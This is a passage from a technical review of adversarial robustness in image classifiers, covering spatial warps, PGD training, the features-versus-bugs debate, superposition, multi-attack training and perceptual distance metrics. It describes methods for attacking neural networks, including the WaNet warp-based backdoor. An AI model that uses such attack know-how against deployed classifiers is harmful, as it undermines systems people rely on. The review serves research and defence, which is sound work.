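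Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for an artificial problem. The label y is +1 or −1, and an input x₀ equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each of d further inputs, x₁ to x_d, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of

$$\frac{2c_t\,y}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where c_t is +1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern. A rotation moves these d inputs around a circle and leaves x₀, which represents the centre pixel, in place. An attacker who can change every input by 4/√d can give all d means the values they would have for the opposite label, so only x₀ remains reliable. If a classifier's accuracy under random rotations is at least 1 − η, its accuracy under this L∞ attack is at most

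$$1 - \frac{(1-p)(1-\eta)}{p}$$

For p = 0.7, a classifier that is 97% accurate under rotations can be at most about 58% accurate under the L∞ attack.

This supports a conflict between the two kinds of robustness less strongly than it appears to. Rotation does not affect x₀, so a classifier that uses only x₀ is invariant to rotation and 70% accurate under either attack. It loses accuracy because it ignores the d fragile inputs. The proof adapts an earlier result that robustness to pixel noise conflicts with accuracy. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial problem, by contrast, the spatial attack moves the robust feature itself, so relying on that feature makes a classifier vulnerable.

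### Spatially robust networks under pixel noise

The narrow reading also suggests that networks that resist rotations should rely less on the features that PGD exploits. But Kamath and colleagues found that networks trained on wider ranges of rotation became more vulnerable to PGD. Under a budget of only 2/255, the robustness of an ordinary convolutional network trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees fell by more than half. The average change needed to reach the boundary between two labels also shrank as the range of training rotations grew. Networks with rotations built into their design showed the same trend.

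A network's architecture may affect robustness differently than its training images do. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) tested networks with rotation- and scale-equivariant layers, whose responses change predictably when an image is rotated or resized. Without adversarial training, a ten-layer network made entirely of equivariant layers reached 64.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.01, and 73.01% under the fast gradient sign method. That budget is about 2.6/255, roughly a third of the usual one.

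Other equivariant designs did much worse. Two of the ten-layer designs fell below 15% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at larger budgets, and almost to zero under PGD. On images already damaged by noise, blur or weather, the ordinary network averaged 7.28% accuracy under a perturbation of 0.01. A design with ordinary and rotation-equivariant branches side by side averaged 13.59%, but three other equivariant designs averaged only 2.76% to 3.01%. Rotation equivariance alone therefore cannot explain the good results.

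Wang and colleagues' theory doesn't close this gap. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the margin between two class scores has the same size for an image and all its rotated copies. This makes the network about equally robust at every angle, but that level of robustness could be low. They also acknowledge that such networks remain susceptible to perturbations that don't resemble the built-in transformations, and most pixel noise is of this kind.

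These results are consistent with those of Kamath and colleagues, because an equivariant network might start out more resistant to pixel noise and then lose some of that resistance when it trains on rotated images. Built-in equivariance does help against the attacks it is designed for. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found this for geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

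### How much of the narrow reading survives

In Kamath and colleagues' experiment, PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 44.88% but hardly changed accuracy under rotations. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that a PGD-trained network still fails on many images under PGD, so it must still use some non-robust features, which a rotation could exploit. But if the same features caused most of both failures, such a large improvement under PGD should have come with a visible improvement under rotations.

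Rotating an image by 30 degrees also changes pixel values far more than PGD is allowed to, so it could overpower features that PGD training has made robust only to small changes. This would explain the lack of protection without a separate cause, but PGD training should then protect against smaller rotations. Wang and Horne's networks trained on robustified images did slightly worse than ordinary ones even at 10 degrees, which is evidence against this explanation, though those networks were not trained with PGD.

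Robustness can also transfer poorly between L2 and L∞ attacks, which both add pixel noise. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), networks trained against both L2 noise and stAdv kept about 77% to 80% accuracy under the L2 attack and 68% to 78% under stAdv, but only 5% to 20% under an L∞ attack. The highest L∞ accuracies came from versions with an added regularization term. The feature account attributes the success of both L2 and L∞ attacks to non-robust features, yet robustness to L2 noise brought little robustness to L∞ noise at the budgets tested. A failure of PGD training to stop rotations therefore counts against the narrow reading but not the wide one, and it doesn't prove that rotations work for a reason unrelated to features.

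The narrow reading is more plausible for smooth warps, because very small ones are approximately additive noise, and because Sun and colleagues found that robustness to PGD and to smooth warps went together. The stAdv results are compatible with partial protection but cannot establish it. A clearer test would run stAdv directly on an ordinary and a PGD-trained version of the same network, with the same limit on displacement, and compare the share of initially correct labels that stay correct under attack.

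## Do adversarial warps carry patterns that a new classifier can learn?

Even if the narrow reading fails, the wide reading might still be right that warps exploit useful features that PGD never uses. On the missing-invariance view, such features need not exist, and the network labels a tilted dog "cat" only because it responds erratically to tilted dogs. Training a new classifier on relabelled warped images could help distinguish these views. If a warp towards "cat" inserts a pattern that marks real cats, a classifier trained on such images under the label "cat" should recognize ordinary cats more often than chance. If the warp only triggers a fault in the first network, it should not help the new classifier recognize cats.

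In some artificial problems, a new classifier can learn useful patterns from adversarial images, and in others it can't. When the phase of the stripes in an image determines its class, shifting the stripes produces an ordinary image of the other class. A new network trained on the shifted images with their new labels would therefore classify every ordinary image correctly. In Goh's example of a mixed feature, the attack changes only the useless component, so a new network trained on the relabelled images would learn nothing that helps it beat chance on ordinary ones.

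### The test in steps

The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues carries over to warps with a different attack in the third step:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training image a wrong target label, either at random or always the next class in the list.
3. Search the allowed warps for one that makes the network output the target, and store the warped image under that label.
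4. Train a new network on the stored images, from new random starting values.
5. Measure its accuracy on ordinary, unwarped test images with their true labels.

Robust features can leak into the relabelled images even when the targets are random. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leak for pixel noise. He took ten weighted sums of pixel values, one per class, from a robust linear classifier, and confirmed mathematically that L2 changes of up to 0.25 could not reverse their correlation with the label. A linear classifier that could use only these sums reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images when trained on the random-target images, and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-target ones.

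Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that total is for the ImageNet categories. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, and guessing gives 10%, so the leak accounts for more of the result than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a nonlinear classifier might extract more. With fixed targets, the accuracy was below chance, as expected when robust features point to the wrong class.

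For warps, the same check would need features that survive warps, such as those of a network trained on worst-of-10 rotations and shifts. Leakage is a greater risk here because a warp can change an object's shape. Some of Alaifari and colleagues' deformed digits had begun to look like their target classes, and observers saw features of the other sex in the skulls that Friedrich and colleagues deformed. People should label a sample of the warped images, because images like these carry a class pattern that people can also see.

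For a fair comparison, the stAdv and PGD training sets should also have the same attack success rate and similar probabilities for the target label. stAdv stops optimizing for the target label once that label's score matches the highest other score, whereas the PGD attack in the original experiment keeps lowering the loss for the target. A new network might learn less from warps that barely succeed only because each image holds a weaker signal.

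Discarding failed attacks can create a false signal. Suppose rotation makes a classifier mistake dogs for cats only when the dogs already looked like cats. The label "cat" would then be informative even without the rotation. Training another network on the unwarped versions of the selected photographs, with the same wrong labels, would show how much this selection contributes.

The new network might also learn to recognize the warp itself. In WaNet, a backdoor attack from 2021, the attacker adds warped images with a chosen label to the training data, and the trained network gives that label to other images warped in the same way. The warp need not resemble anything in ordinary images of the class, so WaNet shows only that a network can learn a warp when trained to. In the relabelling test, a network that relied on the warp could fail to learn a real pattern and so do poorly on the test images.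 Learning the warp could not improve its accuracy on those images, because they are unwarped.

Success in this test would be strong evidence for the wide reading, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a rotation might fool a network by removing a pattern instead of adding one. If rotating an image of a truck removes the horizontal edge by which a network recognizes it, the network may default to "bird" even though the image contains no bird features. A new network would learn nothing about birds from that image, even though the edge was a useful feature. Crawford and colleagues' comparison of independently trained networks would detect the loss, because the other networks' predictions should also change.

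### Why Wang and Horne did not run it

Wang and Horne planned spatial versions of both the robustified and the relabelled dataset, using networks designed to tolerate rotations and shifts, but built neither. They rejected the robustified version because it would give the same object different labels in different poses, which would not help training.

The objection is sound if the procedure can only move the starting image. No rotation gives a photograph of a dog the features of a ship, so the result would be a tilted dog labelled "ship". But Ilyas and colleagues' procedure adjusts pixel values freely. If a spatially robust network supplied the features, the procedure could change the image until the network responded to it as it does to a ship, and the label would no longer be arbitrary. The objection also does not apply to the relabelled version, where the images are supposed to look mislabelled.

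Wang and Horne dropped the relabelled version because they could not reach the published accuracies for PGD, even after a careful search over several training settings. Without that reference point, a failure with warps would have meant little. The original result is reproducible but sensitive to the set-up. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) repeated the fixed-target experiment with a smaller network and a larger L2 budget and obtained 33.2% accuracy, compared with the original 43.7%. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, he obtained 23.7%.

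Nobody appears to have published a version of the test for rotations, translations or smooth warps, although one could be a side result in a paper on another subject. The most direct prediction of the wide reading therefore seems to have gone untested since 2020.

### What a warp could carry

A warp's three parameters can encode a class label. Choosing one of the 775 poses in the grid can convey up to 9.6 bits of information, and identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3. An attacker could assign a rotation to each class, such as −30 degrees for "cat" and −24 for "dog". A new network could learn this code from the black corners that rotation leaves, but the code would not help it classify upright test images.

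The new network can learn about ordinary images from the warped ones only if the pose itself is typical of the target class. The stripes meet this condition because changing one parameter completely changes their class pattern. In photographs, a rotation can only turn edges and textures that are already there. The rotation could still carry a pattern if, for example, birds in CIFAR-10 tended to sit at steeper angles than frogs. Position is less likely to carry one, because making networks less sensitive to one-pixel shifts reduces their accuracy little or not at all.

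Wang and Horne's ordinary training randomly shifts each image by up to 4 pixels, more than the attack's limit of 3. Training the new network this way would obscure most of what it could learn from adversarial shifts, so the test would have to omit the random shifts, at least for attacks that shift images.

A flow field for a CIFAR-10 image contains 2,048 numbers, which gives it a lot of room to carry a pattern. stAdv reached its chosen label on about 99% of images, so few would have to be discarded from the new training set. Small displacements can also imitate pixel noise. The L2 budget of 0.5 in the original experiment allows a change of about 0.009 per value when spread evenly over all 3,072 values. A displacement of 0.18 pixel produces the same change where brightness rises by 0.05 from one pixel to the next.

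A flow field cannot imitate pixel noise in flat areas, and each flow vector has only two components to match changes in three colours. The smoothness penalty also discourages displacements that alternate between neighbouring pixels, as pixel noise can. Still, a flow field can probably reproduce part of the perturbation PGD adds to an image, so a new classifier is more likely to learn patterns from smooth warps than from rotations.

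Such a result might support only the narrow reading, because the warps could be adding the same patterns as PGD. It would help to repeat the test with warps made against a PGD-trained network, which relies much less on features that small pixel changes can reverse. If a new network trained on those warped images still learned to classify ordinary images, the patterns it learned would be better candidates for features that are fragile only under warps.

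### Bugs and features under pixel noise

Experiments inside norm balls show that an attack can find useful patterns or mere faults in the same network, depending on how it searches. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. Let f be the network under attack and f_i one of ten further networks trained from different starting values. The attack minimizes

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

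so it pushes f towards the target label while keeping the other networks at the true label y. If a change inserted a pattern that real cats share, the other ten networks should respond to it, and the added term would discourage that change.

In the table, transfer is the share of attacks that make a newly trained network, not among the ten, output the target label. The last two columns describe a network trained on relabelled images with the next class as the target. They show how often its predictions on ordinary test images match the true label and how often they match the next class.

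| Attack | Success on f | Transfer | True label | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A new network trained on Nakkiran's adversarial examples learns almost nothing except to associate their visible content with the wrong label. These examples fool the original network about as often as PGD examples do, so a high success rate is not evidence that an attack uses patterns other networks would recognize. The near-perfect success rate of stAdv could therefore occur whether or not warps carry such patterns.

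Ilyas and his co-authors replied that their account already allowed for such faults. Nakkiran did have to add a term to the attack to avoid useful features, while plain PGD finds them without that term. But in his L∞ run with plain PGD, the new network chose the next class more often than the true one, the reverse of the original result.

Nobody knows whether a warp attack, by default, exploits real features of the target class or faults peculiar to one network. PGD and stAdv both follow the gradient, which Nakkiran suggests has a component pointing towards those features. A grid search over poses doesn't use the gradient and selects any pose that makes the network fail, so it may be more likely to find faults peculiar to that network.

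Nakkiran also shows how training can create faults when the data contain no fragile pattern. His images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and wrong labels on 10% of them. A simple linear classifier can withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.9. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including the mislabelled ones, its predictions changed on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network. The missing-invariance view requires a fault of this general kind, in what the network learned rather than in any pattern that predicts the label.

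*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) disputes that relabelled training detects features at all. In its model, ordinary images lie near a thin surface, and the network's decision boundary runs just below the images of cats and just above those of guacamole, the other class in its example. An attack pushes each cat image down through the boundary and each guacamole image up through it. A new network trained on the relabelled images places its boundary between the two displaced groups, which leaves the original cat images on the cat side. On this account, the new network classifies ordinary images correctly because of this geometry, without having learned a pattern that marks cats.

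This explanation fits rotations less well than it fits pixel noise. A slightly rotated photograph is still a plausible photograph, so it should stay close to the surface. If a new classifier learned successfully from relabelled rotations, that success would therefore be harder to attribute to geometry alone.

### Usefulness across training methods

Li and colleagues set a higher standard for a useful feature, which a relabelling test for warps could also adopt. They followed Ilyas and colleagues' procedure to build their own robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The non-robust images match the internal responses of an ordinary network instead of an adversarially trained one. They trained networks on each version in four ways: ordinary labelled training, contrastive learning (which matches altered copies of the same image), filling in hidden patches, and removing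 noise. They then used a linear classifier on top of each network to measure how much the network had learned about the classes.

For each of the four methods, they divided the accuracy by the same method's accuracy with natural images, then took the lowest ratio. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.307 for non-robust images and 0.791 for robustified ones. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 0.134 for non-robust images and 0.672 for robustified ones, although ordinary labelled training gave the non-robust images a ratio of 0.645.

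Adversarial examples followed the same division. They transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. If only networks trained with labels could learn from relabelled warps, the warps would match this result for pixel noise. A pattern that worked for all four methods would be stronger evidence that warps change something general about the objects. Results from contrastive learning would need careful interpretation, because it trains a network to ignore some changes to an image, and this alone could remove the network's sensitivity to a warp.

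### Features that share neurons

Work from 2025 and 2026 traces adversarial examples to the way networks store information. A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. In this literature, a feature is a concept that the network represents as a direction in a layer. It need not correlate with the label. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i of length 1, the network's reading for feature j is

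$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

where h is the layer's combined response. The sum is interference from other features. On ordinary images few features are active, so interference stays small. But if an attacker raises 100 features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with "cat" by 0.05, the reading for "cat" rises by 0.5 without any cat in the picture.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, vulnerability generally rose with the amount of superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. They could not control superposition in a real image classifier, where they showed only that adversarial training lowered an indirect measure of it and that PGD made 2.8 times as many features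 active in the last stage of a ResNet-18.

They also suggest that the relabelling result occurs because an attack activates a combination of useful features that happen to interfere with the target. They did not test this explanation by training on relabelled images.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested how superposition affects the transfer of attacks between networks. They trained small networks to identify which of several groups of inputs had the largest total. When the inputs were independent, different networks arranged the overlapping directions differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. Attacks transferred 33% of the time when inputs tended to be active together in pairs, and 98% of the time when a single cyclic pattern governed all the inputs. When the networks had enough dimensions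 to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

Stevinson and colleagues partly confirmed the mechanism in image classifiers. When a CIFAR-10 network had to pass its information through two dimensions before choosing among ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly cautions that a formula for the attack does not establish superposition as the source of the problem.

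Two networks can share a fault because training on the same data gave them similarly arranged features. Transfer alone therefore does not prove that an attack inserts evidence for the target class, which weakens an argument for the feature account.

None of this work tested warps. Interference requires many small activations that add up in the same direction. A flow field has enough degrees of freedom to produce these, but a rotation changes all the activations through one angle, and many of their effects may cancel. Superposition is therefore a more natural explanation for stAdv than for the 775-point grid.

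### Whether warps transfer

Transfer is easier to measure than learning from relabelled images, and for pixel noise the two are correlated. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target images made by attacking a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that did better on ordinary test images. In their reply to Nakkiran, they report that his examples fit the same trend, with almost no transfer and almost no learning.

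The feature account predicts that warps made against one network should fool others, and in particular should produce the same wrong label. The evidence for this is indirect. If Xiao and colleagues reused warps made against undefended networks, their success rates of 30% to 49% on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks would show substantial transfer. Friedrich and colleagues' skull deformations also often changed other classifiers' predictions, but people could see the change of sex, so this result is little evidence about warps that people don't notice.

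Even a high transfer rate could be misleading for rotations and shifts. One random transformation makes the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues misclassify 39% of images, so a pose chosen against one network will often fool another by chance. A fair measurement would compare chosen poses with random ones of the same size and count how often both networks give the same wrong label. It would also have to account for similar classes, since two networks may both call a tilted dog a cat because they often confuse dogs with cats.

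## Can robustness be defined and trained for many kinds of change at once?

If a network withstands only pixel noise, or only rotations, an attacker can easily switch to another kind of change. Researchers have tried to cover more kinds of change by training on several perturbation sets together, replacing the norm with a distance closer to human vision, and testing networks on attacks not used in training.

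### Training against several perturbation sets

The simplest wider definition uses a union of attacks, where the attacker may either add noise within a norm ball or rotate and shift the image within fixed limits, choosing whichever works better on each image. A feature can be robust to each attack separately and still fail against the union. Suppose a feature matches the label with a strength of 1 on every image. Noise can lower this to −0.5 on half the images, and a shift can do the same on the other half. Each attack alone leaves an average correlation of 0.25, but an attacker who may use either one lowers it to −0.5.

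Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against unions of perturbation sets. For every training image, they computed one adversarial example per set. Their "max" strategy trains on the example with the highest loss, and "avg" trains on all of them. They combined the rotations and shifts from Engstrom and colleagues' attack with L∞ noise of up to 0.3 on MNIST and up to 4/255, half the usual limit, on CIFAR-10.

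In the table, "union" is the share of 1,000 test images that the network labels correctly under both attacks, and "mean" is its average accuracy across the two attacks. The last row shows the best result possible if one network could match each specialized network on its own attack.

| Training | MNIST, union | MNIST, mean | CIFAR-10, union | CIFAR-10, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
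| L∞ noise only | 0.2% | 45.8% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 0.0% | 47.3% | 0.0% | 41.3% |
| Both, "avg" | 82.9% | 87.3% | 65.2% | 73.0% |
| Both, "max" | 83.8% | 87.6% | 65.7% | 72.4% |
| No trade-off | 91.4% | 93.0% | 71.0% | 76.8% |

Training on both attacks works far better than training on either alone, but it loses some accuracy. The mean over the two attacks measures this loss more cleanly than the union, because the best possible union assumes that the two attacks fail on the same images as far as possible. By the mean, the better strategy loses about 5 percentage points per attack on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. This loss is much smaller than in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial problem, where no classifier could do much better than chance on average over the two attacks.

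Training against three kinds of noise at once worked less well than training against noise and rotations. When Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against L1, L2 and L∞ noise (the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), the strongest attacks still changed about half of its labels. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. L∞ noise cannot lift a black pixel over that threshold, but L1 and L2 noise can, because it may change a few pixels a lot. PGD, which follows the gradient, never found those changes because the gradient is zero below the threshold, so the network seemed robust until they tried attacks that don't use gradients.

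An attacker can also mix the two kinds of change in one image. Tramèr and Boneh gave the rotation and shift a fraction β of their full range, and the noise a fraction 1 − β of its budget. Against the "max" networks, the mixed attack lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing L∞ with L1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

A linear classifier shows why mixing two kinds of noise differs from mixing noise with rotation. Halving the noise halves its effect on the classifier's output, so an attacker who divides a budget between two kinds of noise does no better than one who uses only the stronger kind. But a rotation of half the size may have nearly as much effect as the full one, and the attacker can then use the other half of the budget for noise.

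*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combines several norms in a single attack. At each step, the attack tries a move suited to each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most, so it can switch between norms as it proceeds. The paper warns that the accuracies of Tramèr and Boneh's noise-trained networks might fall if the attacks restarted from several random points, and says that Tramèr and Boneh mention no restarts. But their paper reports 20 restarts for the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, so this objection is weak. The step-by-step method suits norms because every move adds something to the pixel values, whereas a rotation has different parameters, which gradient steps search badly.

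Training time is the other obstacle, because computing every attack for every image multiplies it. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reviews faster methods that pick one attack at a time, either at random or by favoring the attacks that the network currently resists least. It describes trade-offs between types of robustness as inherent, and finds that networks trained from scratch often resist some attacks better than others.

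Recent progress on unions has mostly concerned noise. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights and reports record CIFAR-10 accuracy against unions of L1, L2 and L∞ balls. One of these unions combines an L∞ budget of 2/255 with an L2 budget of 0.5. The L∞ ball adds nothing to this union because its corners are only 0.43 from its centre in L2 distance, so it lies entirely inside the L2 ball. Neither of the two unions tested includes a warp.

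### A distance based on a network's responses

A union covers only the attacks that someone has thought to include, whereas a distance that measured how different two images look would cover every subtle change at once. One older candidate is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, variance and covariance of pixel values in matching windows of two images. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020) used it in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images* to limit attacks that combine colour changes with rotations and similar movements, and found these attacks harder to train against than norm-bounded ones.

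SSIM suits colour changes better than warps. If an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes shifts by one pixel, its average and variance stay the same, but its covariance with the original image becomes negative. SSIM then falls from 1 to about −1, its lowest value, although people still see the same stripes.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which compares how a neural network responds to two images. At each position in each layer, the network produces a list of responses. LPIPS scales this list to length 1, which gives ĝ, then divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer:

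$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat{g}_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat{g}_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right), \qquad d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Here w and h are the width and height of a layer, and L is the number of layers. Suppose a layer responds to one image with (3, 4) at some position and to the other with (4, 3). Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), whose squared distance is 0.08. If every position in the layer differs by this much, the layer adds 0.08 to the squared LPIPS distance, regardless of the layer's size. If no other layer differs, the LPIPS distance is about 0.28.

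Perceptual adversarial training uses the usual min-max formula, with all images within a fixed LPIPS distance as the perturbation set. Projecting back into this set is difficult because a network defines its shape. In training, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore let the attack leave the set but charge it for doing so:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}), y) - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\, d(\tilde{x}, x) - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

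The penalty is zero inside the set and grows with distance from it. A slower version used for testing adjusts λ and ensures that the final image is within the limit.

The distance can be computed with a separate network, such as AlexNet (an image classifier from 2012), or with the network being trained. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. "Recolouring" is an attack that changes colours across the image, and "union" is accuracy when the attacker may choose any of the four attacks.

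| Training | Natural | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | stAdv | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| stAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| LPIPS, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
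| LPIPS, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The AlexNet version withstands stAdv better than a network trained on stAdv, even though it never trained on that attack. However, it loses 23 points of natural accuracy. The version that uses its own responses keeps more natural accuracy. Its union accuracy is about the same as that of training on the worst of the four attacks, but it needs no list of attacks and takes a quarter of the time.

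On ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, the best perceptual network reached a union accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 12.3% after L2 training. This union also includes an attack on the compressed JPEG form of an image. Against stAdv alone, the perceptual network's accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 65.3% for a network trained on stAdv. The perceptual network's natural accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% after ordinary training.

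Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the wide protection to the shape of the set of changes used in training. They found that Lp distances varied enormously across adversarial images from different attacks, while LPIPS distances were similar for changes that people noticed about equally often. A norm ball large enough to include the warps would also include a lot of visible noise, whereas an LPIPS limit can include moderate amounts of both. The perceptual network was not trained on stAdv, but its training probably included many images much like those that stAdv produces.

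The definition also excludes visible but harmless changes, such as a 30-degree rotation, because Laidlaw and colleagues want to cover only changes that people cannot see.

### Whether an attacker can fool the distance

A distance computed by a neural network, such as LPIPS, may have adversarial examples of its own. An attacker could look for an image that LPIPS places close to the original although people see something different, and the perturbation set would then include real changes of content. An attacker could also look for a harmless change to which LPIPS assigns a large distance. That change would fall outside the set, so training would not cover it. This danger led Mangal and colleagues to reject neural networks as measures of similarity.

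A distance built from AlexNet's responses probably handles small shifts poorly, because AlexNet subsamples heavily. It may exaggerate some of these shifts and therefore exclude them.

If the distance is computed from the network being trained, the set of allowed perturbations changes as the network learns. A change that strongly disturbs the network's responses counts as large, so the limit can exclude it from the attack even though it is especially likely to alter the predicted label. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this circularity in testing by using the same AlexNet to measure distance for every network.

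They also compared the distance with human judgements. Participants saw two images in succession, for one second each, and said whether they were the same. They collected 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs from seven attacks at three strengths. The share of pairs that people called different had a correlation of 0.94 with the average AlexNet-based LPIPS distance. The correlation was this high even though two of the seven attacks optimize images directly within the LPIPS limit.

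That result answers only part of the objection. The correlation compares averages for whole attacks, which can hide individual images on which LPIPS is inaccurate. The attacks also searched for images that fool the classifier, not for images on which LPIPS and human judgments differ.

Perceptual training also does not make networks robust throughout its own set. The strongest LPIPS attack lowered the best network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The networks withstand familiar attacks inside the set much better than they withstand attacks that search it directly.

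### Charging for the movement of brightness

The Wasserstein distance measures movement without a trained network. It treats brightness as material spread over the pixels and asks for the cheapest way to rearrange one image into another:

$$W(x, x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij}$$

Here Π_ij is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the weight on each unit moved, such as the distance between the two pixels. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its value in x, and the amounts arriving must add up to its value in x′.

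If a single white pixel on a black background moves right by 0.3 pixels, interpolation transfers 0.3 of its brightness to the neighbouring pixel. The transport cost, which is the brightness moved times the distance, is 0.3. Moving the same brightness to a pixel 20 places away would have a transport cost of 6, although both changes have an L∞ distance of 0.3. The transport cost also keeps growing as an object moves further, unlike the L2 distance.

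*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) adapts PGD to this distance. The projection is difficult because Π has over a million entries for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, so the method solves a smoothed version of the problem. It repeatedly rescales the rows of a table to match the starting image and the columns to match the projected one, while adjusting a third variable until the total transport cost meets the limit.

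The approximation weakened the attack. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computed exact distances for the projected images and found them always much smaller than the limit. A network that survived the attack may therefore be less robust than it seemed.

A Wasserstein ball also describes warps imperfectly. It is better understood as a set of local rearrangements of brightness, some of which look like small warps. Enlarging a white shape on a black background falls outside the ball because it adds brightness, which no rearrangement can do. The ball also contains fine noise that swaps brightness between neighbouring pixels, since neighbours don't have to move alike.

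### Testing on attacks held out of training

Any distance or list of attacks can become a target that defences fit too closely. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* therefore grades networks on attacks that their designers should not train on. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, includes optimized fog, snow and JPEG changes, and a smoothed version of stAdv called Elastic. For each attack A, a network M receives the score

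$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is accuracy under attack at six strengths, and ATA is the best accuracy that training directly on A achieved at each strength. A score of 100 thus means that the network does as well as one trained for the purpose. The overall score averages six held-out attacks.

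L∞ training showed why held-out tests matter. On ImageNet-100, raising the training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the L∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the held-out score from 42.3 to 31.8. A designer who tested only against L∞ noise would have missed the decline. L2 training reached a held-out score of 50.7, and training on L2 and L∞ together reached 50.9 with twice the computation.

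An expanded version of the benchmark, which also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023), added eighteen new attacks and based its main score on eight, including Elastic. The table shows ImageNet accuracies that *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* reports for this version. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design than ResNet-50, and the large ConvNeXt network was also trained on a bigger set of ImageNet photographs.

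| Network and training | Natural | L∞, 4/255 | Elastic | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 (5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 23.8% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 19.2% |

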